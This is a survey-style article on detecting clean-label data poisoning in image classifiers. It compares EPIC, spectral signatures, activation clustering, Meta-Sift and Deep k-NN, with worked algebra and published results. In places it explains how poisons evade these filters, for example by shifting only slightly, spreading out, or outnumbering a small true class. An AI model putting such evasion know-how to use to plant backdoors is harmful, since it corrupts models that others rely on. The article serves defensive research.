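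The evidence for that conclusion comes from one filter tested against unusually large attacks. The attacks poisoned 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 4% of the dataset, instead of the usual 500. The reported counts are consistent with a filter that screens only the base class, where 2,000 of the 5,000 images were poisons. An outlier filter depends on poisons being rare, but here they made up much of the data that defined normal for the filter. It caught 12% of the poisons when it removed a tenth of the class. It might do better or worse against 500 poisons, and Geiping and colleagues don't report whether the attacks still worked after filtering. The result is also weak evidence about other detectors, because Geiping and colleagues criticize several, including the neighbor-label test, as designed for weaker attacks but give numbers only for this filter.

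Their other defense was to add random noise to the gradients during training, to keep any small group of images from steering the training. Getting attack success below 15% reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and an attacker who knew the noise level could add the same noise while making the poisons and recover much of the lost attack success.

Other work suggests that the poisons leave a trace in earlier layers. Huang and colleagues plotted features from the layers of a victim model trained from scratch with 50 MetaPoison images in its training set. In the early layers, the poisons lay among images of the target's true class. They joined their own class only in the last feature layer, and even there they stayed on the side nearer the target's true class. This evidence comes from a single attack, and MetaPoison is not gradient matching, though the two have the same goal.

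Transfer learning provides similar evidence for gradient matching. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) argue in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* that last-layer features generally reveal collision poisons but not always gradient-matching ones. They summarized each image by the mean and variance of its feature maps at every normalization layer of a frozen extractor. On these statistics, successful gradient-matching poisons overlapped almost exactly with clean images of the true class. The attacker in these tests knew the extractor, and the extractor had never trained on the poisons. Someone who trains from scratch would need to get such an extractor from elsewhere.

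### EPIC looks for loners among the gradients

Since the attack works through gradients, a defender might look for it there. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) presents a defense called EPIC, based on the claim that only the poisons with unusual gradients matter.

They call a set of poisons *effective* if the attack succeeds with that set alone and fails without it. They tried different combinations of 500 poisons to find the smallest effective set. For gradient matching with a model trained from scratch, it contained about 8% of the poisons, or 40 images. For Bullseye Polytope with a frozen extractor, it contained about 90%. Nobody can try every combination of 500 poisons, so the gradient matching figure is only the size of the smallest set they found.

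Their explanation is that a small pixel change can bring only a few images' gradients close to the target's. Those few start from different photographs and approach the target by different routes, so after the first epochs their gradients differ from one another and from those of clean frogs. The other poisons don't get as close and stay in larger groups with similar gradients. The attack's formula doesn't require any single poison's gradient to be close to the target's. It constrains only the sum of the poisons' gradients, and in the two-weight example neither poison's gradient is close by itself. But the two gradients in that example are very different from each other, as in the explanation.

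EPIC first trains on all the data for 10 to 30 epochs. Then it treats each class separately:

1. Compute a gradient for every image in the class.
2. Choose a set *S* of *medoids*, images that stand for the groups around them, so that the total distance from each image to its nearest medoid, Σ_i min_{j∈S} ‖*g*_i − *g*_j‖, is as small as possible. An exact solution would take too long, so EPIC adds medoids one by one, always the one that helps most. Their number is 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.
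3. Assign each image to its nearest medoid.
4. Delete every medoid that has no image but itself.

Training continues on the remaining images, and the procedure repeats every few epochs. If a class of ten images has three medoids, with groups of six, three and one, EPIC deletes the image that is alone in its group.

Full gradients are too long to compare, so EPIC uses a stand-in, the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer. For an ordinary classifier this equals *W*ᵀ(*p* − *y*), where *W* holds the last layer's weights, *p* is the list of class probabilities the network outputs, and *y* is the label written as a list with a single 1. Within a class, *W* and *y* are the same for every image, so two frog images are close together in EPIC's gradient space if the network gives them similar class probabilities. EPIC looks for frog images with unusual predictions, which a clean but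 odd photograph can also have. But it does more than find badly classified images. When Yang and colleagues instead dropped the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, they lost more clean images and missed many of the effective poisons.

EPIC was tested on 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 made by gradient matching at ε = 8, with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. In the table, Deep k-NN is the neighbor-label test, and spectral signatures and activation clustering are detectors designed for mislabeled backdoors.

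| Defense | Attack success, 40 epochs | Clean accuracy, 40 epochs | Attack success, 200 epochs | Clean accuracy, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 45% | 95.0% |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 11% | 90.9% |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.7% | 90.9% | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.3% | 89.0% | 1.0% | 89.7% |
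| EPIC, 30% medoids | 1.0% | 87.0% | 0.7% | 87.1% |

In the longer runs, EPIC with 10% medoids stopped nearly all of the attacks and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. At ε = 16, over 40 epochs and 20 poisoned datasets, it cut attack success from 90% to 10% with 10% medoids and to zero with 20%. It also cut success from 86% to 1% for Bullseye Polytope with a frozen extractor, and from 79% to 12% for Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor made by gradient matching. The older detectors did better than the near-random filtering result would suggest, particularly over 200 epochs, but the comparison doesn't include how many poisons they removed.

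In the comparison by Han and colleagues, EPIC discarded about 40% of all images and still caught fewer poisons than random deletion would, so low attack success doesn't prove that EPIC works for the stated reason. The result does fit that explanation quite well, because if only about 40 poisons are effective and the rest sit in large groups, a search for isolated points should find few poisons and still stop the attack. Han and colleagues did not check whether the poisons EPIC removed were the effective ones.

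Data loss alone is an unlikely explanation. When Geiping and colleagues randomly discarded half of a poisoned ImageNet dataset, including poisons, the attack still succeeded in all five runs. When they discarded 70%, it succeeded in three of five.

EPIC lowers accuracy more when the victim has less training data. In the transfer-learning tests by Yang and colleagues, the victim trained the last layer on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, and accuracy did not fall. De Gaspari and colleagues gave the victim 500 images, 50 per class, that the extractor had not seen. EPIC again stopped every attack, but accuracy dropped from 89% to between 70% and 74% with 10% or 20% medoids, and to 33% or less with 30%.

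An attacker who knows about EPIC could try to make effective poisons whose gradients resemble one another, so that none is left alone in its group. Yang and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation, because the gradients would have to stay similar throughout training, and they suspect it would weaken the attack, but they did not test it. They also leave open whether an attacker could get the same result by choosing the starting photographs more carefully.

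## Why do detectors built for mislabeled backdoors miss these poisons?

Two of the filters that Yang and colleagues compared with EPIC, activation clustering and spectral signatures, come from work on mislabeled backdoors. Both train a network on the suspect data, then search each class's feature vectors for a group that is separate from the rest. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes filters of this kind as effective against many mislabeled and patch-based poisons. Whether they also find clean-label poisons, such as altered frog images labeled "frog", depends on how many there are and how far their features lie from those of the other frogs.

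### What the two detectors assume

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, compress each feature vector to ten numbers and divide each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so a further test is needed to determine whether one of them is poison. The simplest test compares their sizes, because clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poisons split 85/15. A slower test is to train a new network without the suspect group and check whether it predicts the given labels for those images. The method relies on the poisons forming one cluster and on k-means finding that cluster rather than some natural division of the class.

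Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, find the direction *v* along which the feature vectors *h*(*x*) of a class vary most. They score each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction, ((*h*(*x*) − average)·*v*)², then delete the images with the highest scores and retrain. The number deleted is 1.5 times the largest number of poisons the defender expects. This method assumes that the poisons differ from the rest of the class along one direction, and by enough to make it the direction of greatest variance. The usual reason for expecting this is that a trigger adds the same feature to every poison (*SCRUB-FL*, 2026).

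Both methods therefore work only when the poisons share a strong common feature, make up a noticeable fraction of the class they are labeled as, and either differ from the rest of that class along one direction or form a single separate cluster.

A mislabeled backdoor meets all of these conditions. Every poison carries the same trigger. The early attacks also needed many poisons. Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor in their traffic-sign classifier by poisoning 10% of a class or less. The wrong label also puts images of one class among those of another. An airplane labeled as a frog still looks like an airplane when a small square is added to it, and the network has to tell airplanes from frogs to classify ordinary pictures. Chen and colleagues found that the poisons' feature vectors lay close to those of clean images from their original class.

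Training makes the separation larger. In a picture of an airplane labeled "frog", the square is the only evidence for the label, so the network learns to respond to it strongly. Tran and colleagues could not detect the poisons from raw pixels. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class in a set of handwritten digits. They sorted only 59% of the images correctly when they clustered raw pixels, compared with nearly 100% when they clustered features. Spectral signatures worked almost as well on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisons to a class of 5,000, and in most runs the filter left fewer than ten. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut attack success from 74% to 2%.

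### How many poisons, and how far away

The effect of the poisons' number and distance can be worked out. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a class consists of poisons, that their average lies a distance *d* from the clean average along some direction, and that each group has variance *s*² in that direction. The average of the whole class then lies *pd* from the clean average and (1 − *p*)*d* from the poisons' average. The variance of the whole class along this direction is

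*s*² + (1 − *p*)(*pd*)² + *p*((1 − *p*)*d*)² = *s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

The distances in the following table are invented.

| Poisons in the class | *p* | *d* | Variance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in 5,000 | 10% | 5*s* | 2.25*s*² |
| 50 in 5,000 | 1% | 5*s* | 0.25*s*² |
| 1 in 900 | 0.11% | 5*s* | 0.03*s*² |
| 500 in 5,000 | 10% | *s* | 0.09*s*² |

Frogs also differ naturally, for instance in whether they sit on leaves or sand. Suppose this difference has a variance of 2*s*². With 10% poisons at a distance of 5*s*, the variance along the poisons' direction is 3.25*s*², and spectral signatures will find that direction. With 1%, the variance is only 1.25*s*², so the filter scores frogs by their background instead, and there is no reason to expect the poisons to score higher than the rest.

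The same quantity matters for activation clustering. K-means looks for the two groups that most reduce the average squared distance between a point and its group's center. Separating the poisons from the clean images reduces this average by *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², while splitting a bell-shaped distribution of variance *s*² down the middle reduces it by about 0.64*s*². With 10% poisons at 5*s*, isolating the poisons gives the larger reduction. With 1% at the same distance, splitting the class in half does, and the size test then treats the class as clean. This calculation ignores the compression to ten numbers, which changes the scale of the distances.

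Tran and colleagues took measurements on a real network that allow a rough check. They report singular values, which become variances when squared and divided by the number of images. The largest value for clean birds was 1,194, a variance of about 285. After they added airplanes with one altered pixel and the label "bird", the largest value was 1,613. The second largest was 1,207, close to the old maximum, so it probably corresponded to the birds' main natural direction.

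If they added 500 airplanes to 5,000 birds, as in their plots, the new variance was about 473. The class average moved by 6.2 units, so the airplanes' average was about 68 units from the birds'. The term *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² accounts for about 380 of the 473. With only 50 airplanes at the same distance, the variance in the airplanes' direction would have been about 135, less than half of the birds' largest natural variance.

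Tran and colleagues also prove that their method works if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and the squared distance between the groups' averages is at least 6σ²/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of the class that is poisoned. This guarantee requires a distance of 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5σ when 1% is. They did not try to find the smallest constant, so the method can succeed at shorter distances, but the required distance still grows as the poisons become rarer.

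### Collisions stand apart until the network trains on them

In the feature extractor that the attacker used, plain collisions share a strong feature and form one cluster, because they all lie near the same target and far from the rest of their class. But there may be too few of them to add much to the class's variance. In the dog-and-fish experiment, Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poison in a class of 900 training images, and it would have to lie about 30*s* from the class average to add even *s*² to the variance. Their fifty frog poisons, in a class of about 5,000, would have to lie about 10*s* away to add the same amount.

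Other collision attacks don't have this protection. Zhu and colleagues placed five poisons among 500 fine-tuning images from ten classes, and Han and colleagues used 500 poisons in a class of 5,000, so in both cases the poisons were about a tenth of their class. If the extractor is frozen and is the one the attacker used, the algebra suggests that both detectors have a fair chance of catching the poisons.

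Attacks that surround the target are a partial exception. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that poisons placed around a target will not always form a recognizable cluster. But Bullseye Polytope puts the average of the poisons' vectors at the target, so however widely the poisons spread, their average is as far from the frogs' average as the target is. A spectral filter can respond to that distance, while the spread is more of a problem for k-means.

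If the victim instead trains every layer, the poisoned frogs move back toward their class during training. Both detectors use the network's features after this has happened. In the formula, *p* stays the same while *d* shrinks. Once the collision is gone, the fifty poisons also have little in common except that they show frogs and contain a faint copy of the airplane.

Training thus has opposite effects on the two kinds of poison. The network can fit a wrong label only by learning the trigger, which pushes mislabeled poisons away from the class. A correct label already matches most of the picture, so the network can fit it without learning the alteration. Shafahi and colleagues did not measure variances, so it is uncertain how much of the distance usually remains.

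The slower test that Chen and colleagues use to judge a cluster also depends on wrong labels. When they removed a cluster of mislabeled digits and trained a new network without it, the network assigned 90% to 98% of the removed images to the class they came from, which revealed the wrong labels. A new network trained from random weights would probably classify a removed group of poisoned frogs as frogs, because collisions rarely carry over to different weights. The group would then pass the test even if k-means had isolated it perfectly. With a frozen extractor, a new last layer would classify the same frogs as airplanes, so the test would work.

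### Gradient matching moves many images a short way

Rarity does not explain why gradient-matching poisons escape detection. Geiping and colleagues poison only 1% of CIFAR-10, but they take all 500 poisons from the base class, where they make up 10% of the 5,000 images. Both detectors work well on mislabeled backdoors at that rate. If these poisons lay at a distance of 5*s*, they would add 2.25*s*² to the variance and be easy to find.

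The better explanation is that these poisons don't move far in representation space. Geiping and colleagues found them about as far from the class average as clean images are. At a distance of *s*, 500 poisons add 0.09*s*² to the variance, which is less than what 50 poisons add at a distance of 5*s*.

The poisons may also move in different directions, because they share no trigger and the attack depends only on the sum of their gradients. Suppose all 500 moved by 5*s*, but in ten groups of 50, with each group's direction at right angles to the others. Each group would make up 1% of the class and add 0.25*s*² of variance along its direction. A spectral filter that uses only one direction would find little, and k-means would have to fit ten small clusters into two groups. The measured distances support the first explanation, a small shift, but don't show how the directions are distributed.

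The choice of layer may matter too. Chen and colleagues got better results from the last hidden layer alone, and suggest that earlier layers mostly add noise. That is sensible for mislabeled poisons, but Huang and colleagues found traces of MetaPoison mainly in earlier layers, and De Gaspari and colleagues found the same for gradient matching.

Both filters nonetheless weakened gradient matching in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but they may not have found most of the poisons. Spectral signatures deletes images from every class, because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. If the defender expects at most 500 poisons, the published algorithm deletes 750 images per class, or 15% of CIFAR-10, so it would remove about 15% of the poisons even if it picked images at random. Removing only the few effective poisons could also be enough to weaken the attack.

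### A correct label does not make a poison inseparable

A label is only one of the things that affect distance in feature space. Collisions in a frozen extractor have correct labels and still stand apart. In tests by Han and colleagues, activation clustering nearly stopped one clean-label backdoor attack but barely affected three others. A wrong label doesn't guarantee separation either, since attackers who know the defense can build backdoors that suppress the separation.

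Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) go further in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, arguing that no detector can work without some assumption about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the network more likely to predict "cat". Cats in unaltered photographs might also wear hats, so nothing in the dataset itself marks these images as an attack. They also found triggers that nobody had planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to an ordinary picture made an ImageNet classifier more likely to predict "tennis ball".

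On this view, the filter only finds unusual groups, and the defender assumes they are poison. That assumption is reasonable when the group is airplanes with a square on them, but much less reasonable when the largest difference within a class is between frogs on leaves and frogs on sand.

### Five ways to choose clean images

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) make the broadest comparison of such assumptions in *META-SIFT*. They wanted to pick a small clean set out of poisoned data, because many defenses need one and a few poisons in it can make them fail. One detector they tested caught 99.95% of poisons when it had 100 clean reference images, but 3% when one of the 100 was a poison.

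They ranked the images of each class by five criteria and kept the 100 least suspicious:

- distance from the average image of the class, measured in pixels;
- distance from a typical image of the class, reconstructed from the trained network;
- the spectral score of Tran and colleagues;
- loss early in training, with a low loss counted as suspicious because networks tend to learn triggers quickly;
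- self-influence, an estimate of how much training on an image changes the network's loss on that same image.

The table shows the percentage of clean images among the 100 chosen from the poisoned class, which is "dog" in CIFAR-10. In the first attack, 1,000 cat images are labeled "dog". Poison Frogs, the feature collision attack, poisons 10% of the dog images. In BadNets, a mislabeled backdoor attack, poisoned images make up a third of the class.

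| Criterion | Cats labeled "dog" | Poison Frogs | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.3 | 90 | 66.7 |
| Distance from average image | 92 | 90 | 63 |
| Distance from reconstructed image | 93.3 | 72.7 | 62 |
| Spectral score | 82.7 | 87 | 76 |
| Early loss | 69 | 92.4 | 67 |
| Self-influence | 72 | 91.7 | 70.3 |

The spectral score did better than chance on BadNets and slightly worse on Poison Frogs, as the variance argument would predict for a network that has trained on the poisons. But a difference of three images in 100 could be due to luck. The other criteria's performance doesn't depend simply on whether the labels are correct. Early loss did worst on the mislabeled cats, probably because networks learn them slowly, so the criterion ranks them as the safest images. On Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, all 100 images chosen by distance from the reconstructed image were poisons.

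Results on other datasets weaken the pattern further. In three sets of ten ImageNet classes, the spectral score chose fewer Poison Frogs images than chance would, and in one set it chose none. On BadNets, it did worse than chance in one of the three sets. Choosing the 100 safest images is also easier than finding every poison, so success here would not make a criterion a good detector. The comparison does show that none of the five criteria is reliable across attacks, including attacks with wrong labels.

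Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, tries to split the data so that a network trained on one part does badly on the other. A small second network learns to weight each image, giving low weights to images that the first network predicts poorly. Five such pairs of networks score randomly altered copies of every image, and Meta-Sift keeps the images with the highest average weight. In every attack they compared, on four datasets, it chose 1,000 images with no poisons among them, as long as poisons were a minority of their class.

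Correct labels still made the task harder for Meta-Sift. On a traffic-sign dataset, it could choose about 4,000 images with hardly any mistakes when the attacker had switched labels, but only about 2,000 when the attacker had altered images and kept their labels correct.

A method that finds some clean images does not necessarily find the poisons. Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift's ranking in reverse, deleting the 1,000 lowest-ranked images from CIFAR-10. This removed an average of 24 to 105 of the 500 poisons, depending on the triggerless attack, while random deletion would remove 10. For gradient matching at ε = 16, it removed about 51, and attack success fell from 95% to 40%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 89.5%. That is a large drop for losing 2% of the images, so some other difference in training may have contributed to both declines.

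### What human inspectors catch

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people could do better. They hired 48 annotators from three data-labeling companies and prepared 16 poisoned sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each set contained 100 poisons made with a different attack. Three annotators inspected each set, viewing every image with its label and deciding whether the image was clean and matched the label.

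The annotators caught 92% of the poisons when the attack only switched labels, and about 89% when it also added a trigger. When the attack altered the images but kept the correct labels, they caught less than 14%. They also flagged 9% of the clean images, so they were only slightly more suspicious of these poisons than of ordinary photographs.

Only 15 of the 48 annotators saw correctly labeled poisons, which came from five attacks, all clean-label backdoors. The study supports the claim that such alterations can pass inspection, but it did not include feature collisions or gradient matching. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, which makes small changes hard to distinguish from poor image quality. Zeng and colleagues do not establish how well people would detect poisons in larger images.

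## When does comparing a point's label with its neighbors' labels expose a poison?

In a feature collision, most images near the poisoned frog in feature space are labeled "airplane". A defender can compare each image's label with its neighbors' labels and remove the images whose labels differ from most of their neighbors'. This mismatch is a more direct clue than the separate group within each class that filters for mislabeled backdoors look for.

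This way of cleaning data long predates clean-label poisons. In 1972, Wilson proposed removing any training example whose label differed from the majority label among its three nearest neighbors, according to Jia, Liu and colleagues in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020). Peri and colleagues applied the idea to clean-label poisons with Deep k-NN, which uses a neural network's features to measure distance.

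### The algorithm

The defender needs a feature extractor that has not trained on the poisons. Deep k-NN then works as follows:

1. Compute the feature vector of every training image.
2. For each image, find the *k* other images whose feature vectors are closest to its own. The search covers all classes.
3. Count the labels of those *k* neighbors.
4. Keep the image if its own label is the most common one or ties for first place. Otherwise mark it for removal.
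5. After checking every image, remove the marked ones and train on the rest.

The test keeps an image if its label is the most common one among its *k* neighbors, even if most of them have other labels. For example, if *k* is 9 and a frog image's neighbors are four frogs, three airplanes and two birds, the image stays. Images marked for removal still count as neighbors until the test has checked every image, so one poison can help another match its neighbors even if the test removes both.

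In their collision experiment, Peri and colleagues first trained a small network on clean CIFAR-10 images. They used its features to screen the clean images and the poisons together, then fine-tuned the same network on the images that passed. The screening therefore happened before training on the poisons could move their features back toward those of their own class. This setup fits a defender who had clean data before the poisons arrived, but that defender would only need to screen the new images.

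The experiment with Convex Polytope, the attack that surrounds the target with several poisons, was closer to ordinary transfer learning. The victim trained an extractor on 48,000 images, then screened 500 other images, five of them poisons, before fine-tuning on them. The same procedure would work for someone who downloads an extractor and adapts it to a small dataset of uncertain origin, but a victim who trains from scratch on untrusted data has no pretrained extractor to screen with.

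### How many neighbors to count

The right *k* depends on how many poisons vote for one another. Suppose that *n* poisons labeled "ship" surround a target frog, and that all other images in the area are clean frogs. Each poison has at most *n* − 1 neighbors labeled "ship", because it doesn't count itself. The remaining neighbors, at least *k* − (*n* − 1) of them, are frogs. The test removes the poison if the frogs outnumber the ships:

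*k* − (*n* − 1) > *n* − 1

This means *k* > 2*n* − 2, so the smallest sufficient value is *k* = 2*n* − 1.

With five poisons, each has at most four other poisons among its neighbors. At *k* = 8 the vote can be a 4–4 tie, which leaves the poison in the dataset. At *k* = 9 frogs have a 5–4 majority. With ten poisons, the vote can tie 9–9 at *k* = 18, and frogs have a 10–9 majority at *k* = 19.

Peri and colleagues give a slightly more cautious rule, *k* > 2*n*. Under the same assumption about the surrounding images, a vote among the target's own neighbors is also certain to go to the true class once *k* exceeds 2*n*. All *n* poisons can be among those neighbors because the target is not a training image.

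Aghakhani and colleagues tested Deep k-NN against Bullseye Polytope, which places the target at the center of its poisons. They used 50 frog images as targets, eight victim networks with frozen feature extractors, and a fine-tuning set of 50 images per class. The table shows how many poisons Deep k-NN removed on average and how often the attack still worked.

| *k* | 5 poisons: removed | 5 poisons: attack success | 10 poisons: removed | 10 poisons: attack success |
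|---|---|---|---|---|
| no test | – | 42.5% | – | 57.8% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 20.5% | 4.3 | 49.3% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 24.8% | 2.7 | 51.8% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 11.8% | 4.9 | 38.8% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 14.8% | 3.9 | 46.8% |
| 8 | 4.8 | 1.3% | 5.7 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0% | 6.5 | 26.5% |
| 16 | 5.0 | 0% | 8.9 | 8.0% |
| 18 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.5 | 3.0% |
| 22 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.9 | 0.3% |

The results fit the calculation well. With five poisons, attack success falls to zero between *k* = 8 and *k* = 10, and with ten it falls nearly to zero between *k* = 18 and *k* = 22. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried 25 poisons, and the test found all of them once *k* was about twice the number of poisons.

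Much smaller values of *k* already catch some poisons. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every other poison is closer than any clean frog, but in practice poisons and clean frogs are mixed together. Even at *k* = 1, the test removed three of the five poisons, so the nearest neighbor of each of those three was not another ship.

The dip at *k* = 2 comes from the rule that a tied vote keeps the point. With one neighbor, the filter removes a poison if that neighbor has a different label. With two, it keeps the poison if either neighbor is labeled ship, since the vote is then at worst a 1–1 tie. The same thing happens between *k* = 3 and *k* = 4, so odd values are better when *k* is small.

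Convex Polytope was easier to stop. With five poisons, *k* = 1 removed an average of 4.3 and cut attack success from 37% to 7%. Its poisons are probably more spread out in the victim's feature space, so each is more likely to have a frog as its closest neighbor and be removed. However, spreading out makes poisons harder to find by searching for tight clusters.

### An upper limit, and the advice on k

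The same counting gives an upper limit on *k*. In a well-separated class of *N* frog images, a clean frog's *N* − 1 nearest neighbors are the other frogs. If the next closest images all belong to one other class, that class outvotes the frogs at *k* = 2*N* − 1, and the test removes the clean frog. In the best case, then, *k* should lie between 2*n* − 1 and 2*N* − 2. With five poisons and 50 images per class, this range is 9 to 98.

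This range is wide, which helps because the defender doesn't know *n*. Peri and colleagues tested different values of *k* against Convex Polytope with the same five poisons and 50 images per class. The attack began to fail consistently at about *k* = 10, and it failed on all eight networks once *k* exceeded 50. A score that combines poisons caught with clean images kept was highest when *k* was between 0.4 and 2 times the class size. Test accuracy fell slightly when *k* exceeded 2 times the class size and sharply when it exceeded 4 times.

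They recommend setting *k* between one and two times the number of images per class, *N*. By the calculation above, *k* = *N* is enough if the poisons around a target make up no more than about half a class. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, with 5,000 images per class, this allows up to about 2,500 poisons, five times the usual 500.

Classes of unequal size need an extra step. Peri and colleagues kept *k* at 100 and reduced the number of frogs, the true class, while leaving every other class at 50. The defense became less reliable when fewer than about 35 frogs remained. A neighborhood of 100 images extends well beyond the frogs, so the frogs have to outvote more than just the five poisons. In the worst case, the neighborhood includes every ship, clean or poisoned, and a poison then has 49 neighbors that share its ship label against 35 frogs.

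Their remedy is to copy the images of small classes until all classes are the same size, then run the test on the enlarged dataset. The 35 frog images then count for 50 votes, a majority of 50 to 49. With copying, the defense worked almost perfectly at every class size they tried. Training on the copies as well raised test accuracy by up to 8% when the class was very small.

They did not test a small base class. If the base class were small, copying its images would also copy the poisons, and each poison's copies would lie at exactly the same point and vote for its label. The vote would still favor the true class if its images outnumbered the poisons after copying, but the margin would be smaller than the original counts suggest.

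### The original results

The table shows the two main tests by Peri and colleagues. The collision test used 16 sets of 50 poisons, and the polytope test used 102 sets of five.

| Attack | *k* | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 74.6% |
| Convex Polytope | 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% | 93.9% |

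In the same collision test, an outlier filter based on distance from the class center found only 49% of the poisons, and one based on a one-class support vector machine found only 21%.

The share of clean images lost was seven times higher in the polytope test than in the collision test. The most likely reason is that the collision test's extractor had already trained on the clean images it was screening, which leaves few of them with the wrong neighbors. That extractor classified only about three quarters of new images correctly, so screening would probably have removed many more clean images if it had never seen them. The polytope test's 4.3% is therefore a better guide to the share of clean images a defender would lose when screening new data.

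Peri and colleagues counted only sets of poisons that had succeeded against an undefended victim, so the share of attacks stopped without a defense was 0% by definition. But an attack that worked once can fail in a second training run, and a defense evaluated this way gets credit for such failures. In their control experiment, deleting a random 10% of the images stopped 33% of the polytope attacks and 12.5% of the collision attacks, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Some of those attacks failed because they had lost a poison, others perhaps because they were unreliable. Deep k-NN stopped far more attacks than random deletion did, so the selection doesn't explain its result.

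Counting only successful attacks could also raise the share of poisons found. A set of poisons succeeds mainly when it lands near the target in the victim's feature space, where the neighbors' labels differ from the poisons' own. Poisons that stay among their own class are harder to find, but they usually do no harm in this kind of attack. Aghakhani and colleagues included failed attacks, and Deep k-NN still removed an average of 4.96 out of five Convex Polytope poisons. With ten poisons it removed 9.6, and raising *k* to 22 did not find the rest, although by then the attack no longer worked at all.

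These tests used few poisons. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 500 poisons on CIFAR-10. Deep k-NN removed fewer than half of them in every setting, although attack success fell to 20% or less.

### Most of the removed images are clean

Aghakhani and colleagues found that with five Bullseye Polytope poisons and a large enough *k*, the test removed about 26 images, including all five poisons, for a precision of about 19%. With ten poisons, it removed about 31 images, for a precision of 32%.

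In both cases the test removed about 21 clean images that the extractor places among another class, such as a cat in an unusual pose whose nearest neighbors are mostly dogs. The number of such images depends on how much the classes overlap in feature space and has little to do with the attack, so the test would presumably have removed about 21 images even if there had been no poisons.

Precision therefore depends mainly on how common the poisons are. If the test again removed 4% of clean images, a defender with 50,000 images would lose about 2,000 clean ones. If the dataset contained 50 poisons and the test caught them all, precision would be about 2.4%, so a list of removed images is poor evidence that someone has attacked the dataset.

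Filtering harms the trained model less than its low precision might suggest. In the polytope tests by Peri and colleagues, accuracy after filtering was 93.9%, about the same as without a defense. However, average accuracy can hide a loss on unusual images, which the test tends to remove.

### Poisons that outnumber the true class

The rule *k* = 2*n* − 1 assumes there are enough clean images of the true class to fill the neighborhood. If there are only *m*, a poison can have at most *m* neighbors from the true class, however large *k* is, and as many as *n* − 1 neighbors that are other poisons. The true class can then win the vote only if *m* is at least *n*.

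When 25 poisoned images labeled "ship" surround a frog target, each poison has up to 24 neighbors that share its label. If the dataset contains only 20 frogs, ships can outnumber frogs 24 to 20 among those neighbors, so the poison's label matches the majority. Increasing *k* adds images from farther away, including clean ships, which make the poison look even more normal.

Aghakhani and colleagues found that when the true class had fewer images than there were poisons, most of the poisons passed the test and the attack still worked. In the example, copying the 20 frogs until they had 50 votes would reverse the result, provided the ship class was already full-sized.

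The problem is most serious for small fine-tuning sets. To outnumber a class, an attacker needs more than 5,000 poisons in the full CIFAR-10 training set, but only 51 in a fine-tuning set with 50 images per class. A rare class may have only a handful of images, and an attacker who can choose the target can pick one from such a class.

### Targets that belong to no class

A target doesn't have to belong to any class in the training data. An attacker may want a model to accept an object it has never seen, such as an item in a luggage scan. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this by trying to make a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no flower class, label ten photographs of flowers as "ship".

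Setting *k* to 50 had stopped the attack completely for frog targets, but the flower attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it required a *k* above 150, and the test then removed more than 70 images. Of these, 45 were clean, about twice as many as in the frog tests.

The removal counts suggest that there were 25 poisons, so each has up to 24 others nearby. If all 24 are among its 50 nearest neighbors (*k* = 50), the remaining 26 are other images. If all 26 were frogs, "frog" would outnumber "ship" 26 to 24. But the images nearest to a flower can come from several classes. If 12 were frogs, eight were birds and six were deer, "ship" would be the most common label, with twice as many neighbors as "frog", even though 26 of the 50 neighbors had other labels.

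A larger *k* helps only when a single class gets more votes than the poisons and any clean ships combined. In this dataset, *k* = 150 is three times the class size and well above 98, the limit at which even well-separated classes can start to lose clean images. No setting both stopped this attack and kept the loss of clean data as low as before.

Requiring a majority instead of a plurality would keep an image only if at least half of its neighbors share its label. This would remove the poisons in the example above, since 24 of their neighbors share their label and 26 do not. It would also remove more clean images, such as the frog with four frogs among its nine neighbors. Aghakhani and colleagues tested only the plurality rule.

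### Poisons that stay in their own class

A vote among a point's neighbors exposes a poison only if the poison's feature vector has moved among those of another class. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this shift and may work less well against attacks that don't cause it.

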